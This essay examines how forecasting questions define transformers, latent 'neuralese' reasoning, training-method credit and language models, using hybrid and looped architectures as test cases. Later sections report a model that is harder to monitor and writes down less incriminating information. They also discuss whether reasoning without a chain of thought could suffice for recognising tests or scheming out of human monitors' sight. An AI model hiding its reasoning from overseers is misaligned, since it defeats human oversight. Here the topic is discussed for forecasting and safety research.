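*S*ₜ = *a*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ*B*ₜᵀ and *y*ₜ = *S*ₜ*C*ₜ,

where *a*ₜ is a single rate of forgetting. If *x* is the value, *B* the key and *C* the query, this is linear attention with forgetting added. With *a*ₜ fixed at 1, so that nothing fades, it is plain linear attention.

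### Why the border is partly a matter of naming

In *Transformers are SSMs* (SSM is short for state-space model), Dao and Gu (2024) worked out this correspondence in general. In the earlier example, if the layer halves its old memory when the second token arrives, it stores (1.5, 5), and the query (2, 1) returns 8. Comparing pairs also gives 8, provided the layer halves the first token's score. Graphcore Research notes in its summary of the paper, also titled *Transformers are SSMs*, that the correspondence holds under specific conditions. For layers that meet them, "linear attention" and "recurrence" are two ways of doing the same calculation.

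KDA has "attention" in its name and Mamba-2 does not, even though KDA is arguably further from plain linear attention. Mamba-2 adds only forgetting, while KDA adds finer forgetting and the correction step. Because of the correction, an early token's influence on a later one depends on the keys of all the tokens in between, whereas in plain linear attention it depends only on the two tokens themselves.

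Writers have labelled KDA both as attention and as recurrent. *Kimi Linear*, the paper in which Moonshot introduced KDA, calls it a linear attention module and describes its state as RNN memory in the same sentence. A blogger named Sébastien says in notes titled *Kimi K3* that it "is not attention, whatever the name says". *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) contrasts attention layers with recurrent ones when discussing Olmo Hybrid, another model of mixed design.

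A clearer way to draw the line is by how a model stores earlier tokens. Self-attention keeps a separate entry for each token, which later tokens can look up, while linear attention, KDA and Mamba-2 all merge the tokens into one memory of fixed size. A definition that separates linear attention from Mamba-2 therefore splits a group of mathematically related methods.

### How hybrid models work

A hybrid model uses fixed-memory layers for most of the mixing and keeps some self-attention. K3 has 23 groups of three KDA layers followed by one self-attention layer, and ends with one more self-attention layer. That makes 69 KDA layers and 24 self-attention layers, which matches Moonshot AI's model card. The self-attention layers use a version called multi-head latent attention, which compresses the stored keys and values.

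The KDA layers greatly reduce memory use. SGLang's guide estimates that a million-token request would need about 105 gigabytes on each graphics processor if all 93 layers used compressed self-attention. In the actual model, the 24 self-attention layers need about 27 gigabytes, and the 69 KDA layers together need about 0.05 gigabytes.

Developers keep the self-attention because a merged memory is bad at exact recall. Ai2 compared its Olmo Hybrid with a similar pure transformer, token by token. The hybrid was better at predicting meaningful words, such as nouns and verbs, and words that depend on keeping track of the situation, such as who a pronoun refers to. Its advantage almost vanished where the text repeated an earlier phrase word for word, because a transformer can look the phrase up. Cerruti and colleagues trained small models of 350 million parameters and also found that mixing the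 two kinds of layer generally improved prediction, though it slowed training.

K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, keeps the 69 KDA layers and changes the other 24. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that those 24 now use sparse attention, in which a learned index picks up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each query to attend to. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super departs further from the original transformer, with 40 Mamba-2 layers and only 8 self-attention layers, according to Raschka's gallery of model designs. Alibaba's Qwen3 Next has 36 Gated DeltaNet layers and 12 attention layers, nearly the same proportions as K3, so a question-writer can't treat hybrids as rare exceptions.

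### Six definitions in use

The wager between Frankle and Rush has the loosest wording, since its proposition's only description of the design is "Transformer-like". A trader who had asked Rush reported in the Manifold comments that a mixture-of-experts model counts as long as its experts are transformers. Another trader asked about hybrids like Jamba, but neither bettor replied in the comments.

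A ruling on hybrids would matter a great deal, because Rush, who bet against the transformer, had state-space models in mind when he made the bet. He said in the CS224U podcast's *Podcast episode* (2022) that he had been interested in one called S4, which worked well on various tasks. A few years later, descendants of S4 do most of the mixing in some hybrids. Rush already expected to lose, because companies training very large models must plan years ahead and avoid risky changes.

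Two other questions judge a new design by comparing it with past changes in architecture. Under Leo Gao's criteria, Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* resolves No only if the leading design differs from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks. It resolves Yes if the design is still "recognizable as a transformer with modifications". Gao would also resolve Yes if it were too close to call which model was best, but that rule covers doubts about performance, not architecture. A design could also fall between the two descriptions if it were too different to be recognizable as a transformer but less of a change than the 2017 move from recurrent networks to transformers.

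Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs* uses the milder change from the 2017 transformer to Meta's Llama 3 as its benchmark. The test is whether the core of the best model in 2027 or 2030 will be recognizable as an improved Llama. The criteria give diffusion and state-space models as examples of new architectures.

Of the six questions, only Robincvgr's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* on Manifold sets a numerical threshold. It counts a hybrid as a transformer if attention does more than half of the mixing between tokens, measured by the parameters in the relevant layers. Linear attention counts as attention, but recurrence, convolution and state-space operations such as Mamba do not. If public information can't settle the matter, the question resolves according to the developer's own description.

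The remaining two rely on lists. Oleg Eterevsky, for Manifold's *When will a non-Transformer model become the top open source LLM?*, lists changes too small to make a model a non-transformer, such as a different number of heads or extra dense layers. The list also covers any other change if Wikipedia would still class the resulting model as a transformer. Eterevsky makes an exception for attention applied to something other than pairs of positions, which counts as a significant change, especially if it makes the model much more efficient.

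Matthew Barnett, who wrote the 2020 Metaculus question, later defined "transformer-like" in far more detail for the Manifold question *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*. To qualify, a model must have self-attention or a close approximation, a network that processes each position separately, and positional encoding (information about each token's place in the text). Barnett allows many modifications, including linear attention (under the name "kernelized attention"), sparse attention, recurrent layers alongside the self-attention, and methods that write several tokens at once.

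### The same models under every definition

Mixture-of-experts and text-diffusion models are useful cases to consider besides the hybrids. A mixture-of-experts model splits the part of each layer that processes single tokens into many "experts" and runs only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, but all 61 of its layers still mix tokens by self-attention. A text-diffusion model starts with a passage of blanks or noise and refines many positions together over several passes, instead of writing one token after another. The network that does the refining can be an ordinary transformer.

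The table applies only the architectural part of each question, as if the model in each column had met the other conditions. "Yes" means the model counts as a transformer, or as transformer-like where the question uses that term.

| Definition | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Nemotron 3 Super | DeepSeek V3 | Text diffusion on a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankle–Rush wager | Probably yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
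| Gao | Probably yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Carlini | Probably yes | Probably no | Yes | No |
| Robincvgr | Yes, if KDA is linear attention | No | Yes | Yes |
| Eterevsky | Probably no | Probably no | Yes | Probably yes |
| Barnett | Unclear | Yes, if it has positional encoding | Yes | Yes |

Only the mixture-of-experts model gets the same answer everywhere. But Eterevsky's list doesn't mention mixtures of experts, and the answer depends on Wikipedia continuing to call such models transformers.

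Whether K3 is a transformer under Robincvgr's definition depends almost entirely on whether KDA is called linear attention or recurrence. If it is linear attention, all 93 layers count as attention and K3 clearly qualifies. If it is recurrence, only 24 layers count, and each would need nearly three times as many mixing parameters as a KDA layer to make up half the total. The fallback is the developer's description, and Moonshot's model card lists both kinds of layer under "attention-layer composition". The case for a Yes would have been much weaker if Moonshot had named the same mechanism Kimi Delta Memory.

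Nemotron 3 Super doesn't get this benefit because Robincvgr names Mamba as an example of what doesn't count. Nemotron's 8 attention layers could hold half the mixing parameters only if they averaged more than five times as many parameters per layer as its Mamba-2 layers.

Whether Eterevsky's exception covers K3 depends on whether KDA applies attention to pairs of positions. Linear attention gives the same result whether it is calculated from pairs or from a running memory, so the exception seems to depend on how the software does the arithmetic. The efficiency gain suggests that Eterevsky meant models like K3 to count as new, but K3 could still count as a transformer under the Wikipedia clause.

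Barnett's definition would accept KDA as kernelized attention or as an added recurrent layer, but K3 has no explicit positional encoding. Its KDA layers indicate order indirectly, because older information has passed through more rounds of forgetting. The definition allows variations in positional encoding but doesn't mention omitting it, so a strict reader would rule K3 out over a component that hardly anyone would consider central to a transformer. Nemotron would need to be checked for the same problem.

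The Barnett and Carlini questions contradict each other most clearly on the text-diffusion model. Barnett explicitly allows non-autoregressive decoding (producing tokens other than one by one), so the model would count as transformer-like. The Carlini question treats diffusion as a new architecture. If such a model led the field on both questions' dates, the transformer would count as having survived under Barnett's question and as having been replaced under Carlini's, even though nobody disagreed about the network itself. Rush was unsure how the wager should treat such a model and said he would have to talk to Frankle. Under Gao's question, someone asked about a related kind of diffusion model and got the reply "Probably not".

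### A numerical threshold

Robincvgr's threshold is useful because two people with the same information should reach the same answer, but only if the question writer specifies what to count and which layers qualify as attention.

The result can depend on what is counted. Self-attention makes up 26% of K3's layers. Measured by memory, using SGLang's estimates, it makes up half at about 2,000 tokens and 99.8% at a million. The claim that self-attention is "more than half of the mixing" could therefore be false by layers but true by memory when the model is reading a longer text. Sources also differ on what they count as a layer. Raschka's gallery lists Nemotron's 40 mixture-of-experts layers separately from its mixing layers, while descriptions of K3 treat the mixing and the experts as parts of one layer. Self-attention is 17% of Nemotron's mixing layers but 9% of all its layers.

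A writer could avoid arguing about names by counting the layers whose memory grows with the text, but this would misclassify some ordinary transformers. Google's Gemma 3 has 62 layers, and 52 of them use sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a limited number of recent tokens. Those layers' memory stops growing once the window is full. By this measure Gemma 3 would be 16% self-attention, and so less of a transformer than K3.

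A better test is whether a layer keeps separate entries for individual earlier tokens, even if only recent ones, and lets later tokens look them up. By this test, Gemma 3 scores 100%, K3 26% and Nemotron 17%. K3.1 Pro also scores 26%, because its sparse layers choose among individual tokens. KDA and Mamba-2 fall in the same category, whatever their developers call them. The test also matches what would worry a researcher who studies attention heads.

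Any threshold can still separate two nearly identical designs. With a cutoff of 50%, a model with 51% qualifying layers and another with 49% would settle the question in opposite ways. Counting layers also requires a published design, and leading companies often keep their designs secret.

### A list of named cases

A list is the easiest definition to apply to designs that already exist. One sentence can say that mixtures of experts count as transformers and pure Mamba models do not, and nobody has to calculate anything. Adding one line on hybrids and one on diffusion would have removed most of the wager's uncertainty.

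The drawback of a list is that it can omit relevant designs. Barnett's list covers activation functions, capsule networks and optimization methods, but it doesn't mention leaving out positional encoding. Longer lists are also more likely to contain clauses that conflict, as Eterevsky's Wikipedia clause and exception do for K3. Relying on Wikipedia keeps the list up to date, but a volunteer could then change the outcome by editing an article.

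Question writers can add cases later, but this may change what people have been forecasting. In August 2025, Jasonb's Manifold question, *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, required a design "meaningfully different from a transformer", and a significant fusion of a transformer with other components could qualify. A later version on Manifold used the phrase "auto-regressive transformer". This makes it clearer why diffusion models qualify, but it shifts attention from how the network is built to how it produces text. It helps less with hybrids, which usually still generate one token at a time. One trader bought Yes partly because Nvidia's Nemotron-H had replaced 92% of its attention layers with Mamba-2, but others could reject the same evidence by arguing that the change was not "significant".

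Naming mechanisms is also unreliable because the names stay in use after the designs change. A rule that excludes "Mamba" and includes "linear attention" classifies two layers differently even when they differ by only one forgetting factor. The list should describe what each example does, so that a renamed version is classified the same way.

### A comparison with a past change

Gao's test and the Carlini test work best when developments are unexpected, because they don't depend on predicting the next mechanism. It is also immediately clear what kind of event they are meant to detect. For a question that runs to 2030, these advantages may matter more than precision about today's models.

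But "as different as" needs a scale, and past changes in architecture suggest several. The move from recurrent networks to transformers changed how tokens mix, and it also let hardware process many tokens at once during training. A pure Mamba-2 model would largely reverse the change in mixing, since it returns to a memory that the network updates token by token, but it would keep much of the benefit of parallel training. It is about as far from a transformer as a recurrent network is if the scale is how tokens mix, but Dao and Gu's correspondence suggests that the distance is much smaller. Someone asked under Gao's question whether Mamba was a transformer, and the discussion never settled it.

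The Carlini test has a more usable scale because it compares two specific models. Rush made a similar comparison for a talk on how transformers had changed over five years. He concluded that the core structure had changed little and that code from 2017 would still look roughly like current code. A question-writer could make this a procedure by giving several engineers the 2017 design and the new one and asking which parts they would have to learn from scratch. They would probably recognize DeepSeek V3 quickly and need much longer to understand K3's memory updates. But the writer would still have to set a limit on how much new learning is allowed, and engineers would disagree about that limit.

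### Choosing between the remedies

For a researcher whose work depends on attention heads, the best definition is probably a threshold based on the share of mixing layers that store separate entries for tokens. The question should also name examples on both sides of the threshold, including a hybrid and a text-diffusion model, and use a comparison with the past for designs where counting layers makes no sense. A researcher worried about a shift away from models that generate one token at a time needs a separate question, because no definition of the network will reliably detect that change.

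It may be better still to ask what share of a model's layers use self-attention, instead of asking a yes-or-no question. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 used self-attention in all 61 of its layers, and K3 uses it in 24 of 93. The share fell from 100% to 26%, yet several of the definitions above would call both models transformers. A forecast of the share in the best open model two years from now would show that movement as it happened. The share is better evidence of a change in design than of how much existing research has become obsolete. It would overstate the latter if the remaining self-attention layers still did most of the looking up, which Ai2's results on repeated phrases make plausible.

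## Defining latent reasoning, training method and source of capability

Meta's Coconut method, short for "chain of continuous thought", lets an ordinary transformer reason without writing text. Forecasting sites have several questions about this kind of latent reasoning, with different definitions of which models qualify.

### How a model can reason without writing

When a language model writes a token, its last layer produces a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The model turns the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, and uses it as its next input.

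*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, a method that gives a model two modes. In language mode the model writes as usual, and in latent mode it skips picking a token and uses its final vector as the next input. Each latent step computes *h*ₖ = *f*(*h*ₖ₋₁), where *h* is the vector and *f* is a full pass through the network.

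Nobody has examples of correct vectors to train on, so the researchers started from written solutions and removed the writing in stages. Suppose a solution has three written steps. They first replace step one with a latent step and train the model to predict the other two steps and the answer. Then they replace step two, and so on until only the answer is in words. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimizes at stage *k* as

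−log *p*(*s*ₖ₊₁, …, *s*ₘ | *h*ₖ, *x*),

where *x* is the problem and *s*ₖ₊₁ to *s*ₘ are the steps still in writing. It describes *h*ₖ as a compressed version of the deleted steps, but Hao and colleagues say that the training does not encourage this. It rewards the vector only for helping to predict what comes next. Anyone hoping to translate the vectors back into the missing sentences may therefore find that the sentences aren't there.

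A recurrent-depth model runs some of its blocks (often called layers) repeatedly before it writes each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built one with 3.5 billion parameters, described in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). According to Raschka, the text passes through two opening blocks, then several times through the same four blocks, then through two closing blocks. On each loop, the four blocks receive their own previous output and the output of the opening blocks. With 32 loops, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 blocks, although the model stores weights for only eight.

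The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training, so whoever runs the model can choose 8, 32 or 64. Extra loops helped with mathematics and coding, but results on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, levelled off after about eight. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each loop adds delay and, in standard software, another set of stored keys and values.

Other looped transformers make a fixed number of passes. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 blocks twice, so it computes like a 44-block transformer whose second half repeats the weights of the first.

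Raschka notes that Geiping's model can still write a chain of thought, and that looping only adds computation before each token. Kahn (2026) writes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* that a looped transformer's only output in natural language is its final answer, which is wrong for the models above. A looped transformer has to produce a token each time it finishes its loops, while Coconut can take hundreds of latent steps in a row without writing anything.

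### Four definitions

In Manifold's *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?*, Schulz defines neuralese by what the architecture allows. A model qualifies if an activation (some of its internal numbers) can pass through part of the network "an arbitrary number of times" without becoming something discrete, such as a token. A model that writes tokens still qualifies if it also feeds vectors back to earlier layers, but tokens that no human can understand don't count as neuralese.

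This definition covers Coconut, which Schulz names, and a recurrent-depth model whose operator chooses the number of loops. It seems to exclude a model that always makes two passes. Schulz's earlier Manifold question with the same definition, *Non-token based CoTs in SOTA reasoning models EOY 2026?*, listed Geiping's model as an example that would count. The later question lists "STAR" instead, which is confusing because the best-known method of that name trains a model on its own written reasoning.

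Read literally, Schulz's definition also covers Kimi K3. The running memories in K3's linear-attention layers go through the same weights at every token without becoming tokens. Schulz counts the best three to five models as state of the art, and K3 was among them by Moonshot's tests. So someone could argue that K3 settled the question, even though it writes out its reasoning like its competitors and Schulz almost certainly didn't intend the definition to cover it.

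Under Biddulph's test in Manifold's *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space to reason?*, a model must produce a latent vector and then reuse the same weights on it at least once, with no natural-language tokens in between. A mixture of latent and written reasoning counts. In November 2025, Biddulph told a trader that Geiping's model would probably count. That reply widened the question considerably, because "at least once" also covers a model with exactly two passes. Such a model may do no more hidden computation than an ordinary transformer with twice as many layers, which would not count.

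The Manifold question *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* comes from Scott Alexander's list of takeaways from AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI. The question's creator, Timothy Johnson, would resolve it Yes if humans can't follow the AI's thinking, whatever the mechanism. He would probably count a chain of thought that began as readable English and became unreadable in training, and thinking in a mixture of text, images and video. He agreed with a commenter that the boundary was "pretty fuzzy" and said he would probably defer to Alexander if Alexander wrote about it.

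Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) takes the term "neuralese recurrence" from the same scenario, where it means feeding vectors back into the model's early layers. The title does not require a leading model. Geiping's team had released their model months before the question opened in June 2025, so if its loops count as neuralese recurrence, the event had already happened. Forecasters evidently had a more significant model in mind, since the Metaculus estimate in November 2025 was December 2027.

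The table applies each definition to the design alone, as if the model were good enough and popular enough to qualify.

| Design | Schulz | Biddulph | Johnson | Metaculus, by its title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Yes | Yes | Probably yes | Yes |
| Recurrent depth, variable loops | Yes | Yes | Depends on the written reasoning | Unclear |
| Looped transformer, two fixed passes | Probably no | Yes | Depends on the written reasoning | Unclear |
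| Kimi K3 | Yes, if read literally | Unclear | Probably no | Unclear |
| Written but unreadable reasoning | No | Probably no | Yes | Probably no |

The differences between these definitions became relevant when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Information reported that part of Astra's network uses recurrent depth. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but Raschka thinks it highly likely. If the report is right, Biddulph's definition covers Astra. Schulz's may also cover it, depending on whether the number of loops is built in or adjustable.

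OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to write down incriminating information. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the text. Raschka points out that the decline in monitorability is mostly associated with shorter and less informative reasoning, which could have causes other than looping. Whatever the cause, researchers can learn less from monitoring the chain of thought, and none of the four definitions would clearly capture this loss.

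### Written but unreadable reasoning

Schulz covered unreadable writing in separate Manifold questions. *By what date will encoded reasoning via linguistic drift be demonstrated* is about a model that develops its own language, beyond abbreviations or switching between human languages. Such a language counts even if people could learn to translate it from a large enough sample. *By what date will encoded reasoning via alien reasoning be demonstrated* is about reasoning in ordinary words whose concepts human experts can't follow.

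Both questions use an ablation, which means removing something and measuring how much worse the model performs. Unreadable passages don't count if the model does just as well without them, which sensibly excludes gibberish that doesn't help. But deleting 500 tokens also removes 500 passes through the network, so performance could fall even if the content was useless. A better test would replace all the passages at once with meaningless filler of the same length, since a model might manage without any one of them but not without all of them.

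Manifold's *Will top open-weight LLMs in 2025 reason opaquely?* combined latent loops, nonsense tokens and strange uses of language in one question. It would resolve Yes if an open model that relied on illegible reasoning beat the best fully legible open models on two standard reasoning benchmarks. Benchmark scores are easy to check, but a model might win because it is larger or has better training data. The question also counted a direct answer with no recurrence as legible, so a model that did more of its reasoning within a single forward pass would not have counted toward a Yes.

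Johnson's "humans can follow" standard could also be made measurable. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) suggests that reasoning is interpretable if people can look at it and answer questions about the model's thinking. A question-writer could specify the readers, the time they get and the score they need. This test would treat latent reasoning fairly, because it would pass a vector that researchers can reliably decode and fail an English paragraph that misleads them.

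### Measuring the depth of hidden computation

A definition of latent reasoning can use a number instead of classifying models by whether they loop. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind define opaque serial depth as the longest run of computation that a model can do between interpretable points, such as written tokens, counting only steps that must happen one after another. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. Adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* steps.

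Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate the depth of a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of length *d* and a text of *S* tokens as roughly

*L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17), with the logarithms rounded up.

For 60 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Running all 60 layers twice doubles it to 10,320. A Coconut version that took 1,000 latent steps would have a depth of about 5.2 million. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, so a threshold of 100,000 would separate such a version from anything people use now. A model that runs its layers twice would stay below the threshold, which seems right.

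The result depends on what counts as an interpretable point. Sheffield and colleagues accept tokens that got their meaning from pretraining on human material, even if reinforcement learning later makes the writing unreadable. They chose this so that people could work out a model's depth from its design and training plan before training starts. They reject tokens that never had a human meaning, such as the new symbols added by a method called abstract chain of thought. Schulz's definition would accept those symbols because they are discrete.

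Depth also gives a reasonable result for Kimi K3. Software normally updates K3's memories one token at a time, but it could get the same result in far fewer steps by working in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues therefore give such models only a moderately higher depth. They admit that the measure has flaws. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high score because of some long but trivial calculations.

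Fabien Roger proposed a threshold of this kind in *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*. By his definition, a model has "text bottlenecks" if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through readable text. He counts only heavy operations, about four per layer, so a pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 operations and the limit is about 250 passes. Geiping's model with 64 loops would use about 1,000 operations. The limit corresponds to about 25,000 layers, or a depth of about 2 million by the other method, using the 60-layer example. A question that uses "100,000 serial steps" as its threshold without naming the counting method could be off by a factor of 20.

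A company can also disclose depth without publishing its design. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This comparison is of limited use because GPT-4's design is also secret. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests reporting depth as a multiple of an open model's, because outsiders could calculate the open model's depth.

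### Performance without a chain of thought

Depth limits what a model could do without writing, but a deep model might make little use of its depth. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues measured performance directly. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning before answering. They estimated how long each problem takes a human, fitted a curve of success against the logarithm of that time, and found the problem length at which the model succeeds half the time.

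That point was about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and had doubled about every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). If the trend continues, it will reach about 25 minutes by 2030. Three minutes may be enough for a model to decide whether a situation looks like a test, but Ward and colleagues think it is probably too short for complex long-term scheming. They regard their figures as a lower bound, because models may not be used to answering without reasoning first.

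A question based on this measure needs a threshold that ordinary progress won't cross. Three minutes would grow to about six after a year at the central estimate, and to nearly 14 at the fast end of the interval. "Will a leading model reach 15 minutes within a year of GPT-5.5?" would therefore detect a break in the trend, while a five-minute threshold would be crossed even at the central estimate. Astra may already have raised the figure. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that it seems able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head".

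The question also must define "without a chain of thought" for a model like Coconut. A test that forbids written reasoning but allows latent steps measures all the reasoning that a human monitor would miss. If the test also forbids latent steps, it leaves out some of that reasoning and could make Coconut look harmless.

Larger models of the old design also get better at answering immediately, so a rising score without a chain of thought doesn't show that the design has changed. Redwood Research proposes comparing the gain without a chain of thought with the gain in overall ability. Suppose a 10-point overall gain used to come with a 5-point gain without a chain of thought. A new method that adds 10 points to both is moving reasoning out of the text.

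### Why "mainly due to" and "essential" cannot be observed

Questions about training and the source of capability are harder to resolve because they concern causes. ThanhDo's Manifold question, *Will Transformer-Based LLMs Make Up ≥75% of Parameters in the Top General*, uses a parameter count instead of the word "mainly". It resolves Yes if transformer-based language models contain at least 75% of the weights in the most capable publicly known general AI system at the end of 2029. The count includes all the experts in a mixture-of-experts model but excludes databases.

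The count is exact, but it measures each component's size rather than its contribution. A system with a 900-billion-parameter language model and a 100-billion-parameter planner would score 90%, even if the planner made every decision. Attaching a 300-billion-parameter image generator to a 700-billion-parameter language model would lower the score to 70%, even if the generator only produced images. AlphaGeometry would score 100%, because its deduction program has no trained weights. Reinforcement learning can't affect the score, because it changes the values of the weights but not their number.

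Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* does ask about causes. Under its resolution criteria, which an AI wrote and which the creator gives low weight, the answer depends on whether anything beyond transformers was "essential to achieving AGI". An invention is essential only if nobody could have built AGI without it, and the first AGI can't establish that because it shows only one way that worked. The criteria would accept statements from leading researchers as evidence, but those researchers would be guessing about systems that nobody built.

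The answer options also overlap. One is that transformers are still key but need breakthroughs, and another covers new foundation models such as Mamba or diffusion. An AGI that combined Mamba layers with self-attention would fit both, as would a diffusion model that used a transformer.

"Mainly due to" fails for a different reason, which is that credit can't be divided between training stages that depend on each other. Suppose a pretrained model solves 5% of a set of problems and reinforcement learning raises this to 90%, but the same reinforcement learning on an untrained network leaves it solving none. Removing reinforcement learning then lowers the score by 85 points, and removing pretraining lowers it by 90. These losses add up to 175 points, although there are only 90 to explain.

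Whether the model's capability is "mainly due to" reinforcement learning or pretraining depends on the rule used to divide the credit. Crediting each stage with what it added when it happened gives reinforcement learning 85 points and pretraining 5. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each stage's contribution over both possible orders, which gives pretraining (5 + 90)/2 = 47.5 points and reinforcement learning (85 + 0)/2 = 42.5.

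Companies don't report how much each source contributes to capability either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without giving each one's share. In Raschka's opinion, Astra's success is mainly due to better training recipes and data, with looping perhaps helping a bit.

### Measurable substitutes

The share of training compute used after pretraining is the most obvious substitute. A question could be whether this share will exceed 50% for a leading model. But reinforcement learning uses compute both to generate the model's attempts and to update its weights. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute, the updates take 40 and generating the attempts takes 80. The share is 29% if only the updates count and 55% if generating the attempts counts too. The question should include both, and it should specify how to classify text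 that a model already trained with reinforcement learning writes for its successor's pretraining.

Even a careful figure for the share of compute used on reinforcement learning measures effort rather than results, because a company could use 60% of its compute this way and gain very little. Companies also rarely publish this figure. Astra's system card describes reinforcement learning in general terms and gives no breakdown of compute.

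If a developer publishes the pretrained version of a model, a better test of where a skill came from is to try that version on the same problems. The question could track the fraction of problems the final model solves reliably that the pretrained model fails in all of 1,000 attempts. Failing all 1,000 puts the pretrained model's success rate on a problem below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, since the limit for no successes in *n* tries is about 3/*n*. A rising fraction would suggest that more abilities were coming from trial and error in reinforcement learning. The test only works if the pretraining data didn't already include solutions from models trained that way.

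Whether a model's weights change during use is closer to a plain fact, but a forecasting question has to distinguish several practices. A model may keep text notes about a customer without changing its weights. A company may retrain its model every week on recent conversations and give everyone the new version. Or the model may update its weights while it works on a single answer, which researchers call test-time training. Sheffield and colleagues count test-time training as hidden reasoning, since the changed weights can carry information from one step to the next, but they don't count retraining between sessions. Both matter to a researcher who worries that safety tests go out of date. A suitable question would be whether a leading model keeps weight changes from one customer's work and uses them in that customer's later sessions.

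Ablations can show how much a component contributes. SMELT, a September 2026 study described by Raschka, compared looped and ordinary transformers with about the same compute per token, number of parameters and memory for stored keys and values. Without matched compute, any gains attributed to looping might have come from the extra computation alone. From fitted curves, SMELT estimated that the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training compute to predict text equally well. This is a useful saving, but it suggests that looping isn't essential at that scale, since an ordinary transformer can match the result with somewhat more compute.

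### What counts as a language model

Isaac King's Manifold question, *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?*, resolves Yes if there exists an architecture that is "unambiguously" both a language model and an AGI, and that could be trained and run with all the computing power in the world when the question was created. Traders complained that it could never resolve No. A No would require showing that every possible language model falls short. Even if the first AGI were something completely different, a language model might still have been capable of reaching AGI.

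The word "unambiguously" creates the opposite problem. Traders asked whether GPT-4o counts, since it handles images and sound as well as text. They also asked about agents that plan with a language model but have separately programmed memory and control. One compared calling such an agent a language model to calling a car a motor with seats. Under King's rules, a vote among Manifold users settles disagreements. If AI systems keep acquiring parts, fewer will be unambiguous cases, and the chance of a Yes could fall without language models becoming any less capable.

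Schulz's much broader definition counts any system that can take in and put out language as a language model, so it excludes AlphaGo, which only plays Go. ThanhDo requires a transformer whose main pretraining objective was to predict the next token. The table shows how each of the three wordings classifies the same systems.

| System | Schulz | ThanhDo | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on text, images and sound | Yes | Yes, if next-token prediction was the main objective | Unclear |
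| Language model that uses tools | Yes | Yes, unless other neural networks exceed 25% of the weights | Unclear |
| Language model after very heavy reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Mamba model trained on text | Yes | No | Probably yes |
| System that learned by trial and error and later learned to talk | Yes | No | Probably no |

Astra fits the first three rows because it works from screenshots, operates a computer with mouse and keyboard, and has had a great deal of reinforcement learning. Schulz's wording clearly includes it. ThanhDo's might too, but that question covers only systems with public or credibly leaked technical details, and it resolves No if nobody can establish the number of parameters. Under King's wording, a vote would decide whether Astra counts.

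The system in the last row would alarm researchers who rely on models resembling people, but Schulz's wording counts it as a language model, just like GPT-3. That wording is fine for a question about neuralese, where the definition only has to exclude systems like AlphaGo. For a question about models' characters, the definition should depend on what the model learned from. For example, it could require that predicting human-written text took up more than half of the model's total training compute, including reinforcement learning. Images, tools and Mamba layers would not by themselves change whether a model qualified. A model could stop qualifying even if its design and the way it talks stayed the same, and these researchers need to know when that happens.

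## Deciding who settles the question and on what evidence

Nobody outside OpenAI can count the layers in GPT-6 Astra or check whether some of them loop. Most leading models are closed in this way, so even a precisely defined question about "the best model" can have no public answer.

### What companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models and practices. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may come from stricter scoring, because the team changed its indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed, such as AI21 Labs, which reported how much computation it used for training in the 2024 index but not in 2025. A forecasting question that relies on a company's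 figures can therefore lose its evidence while it is still open.

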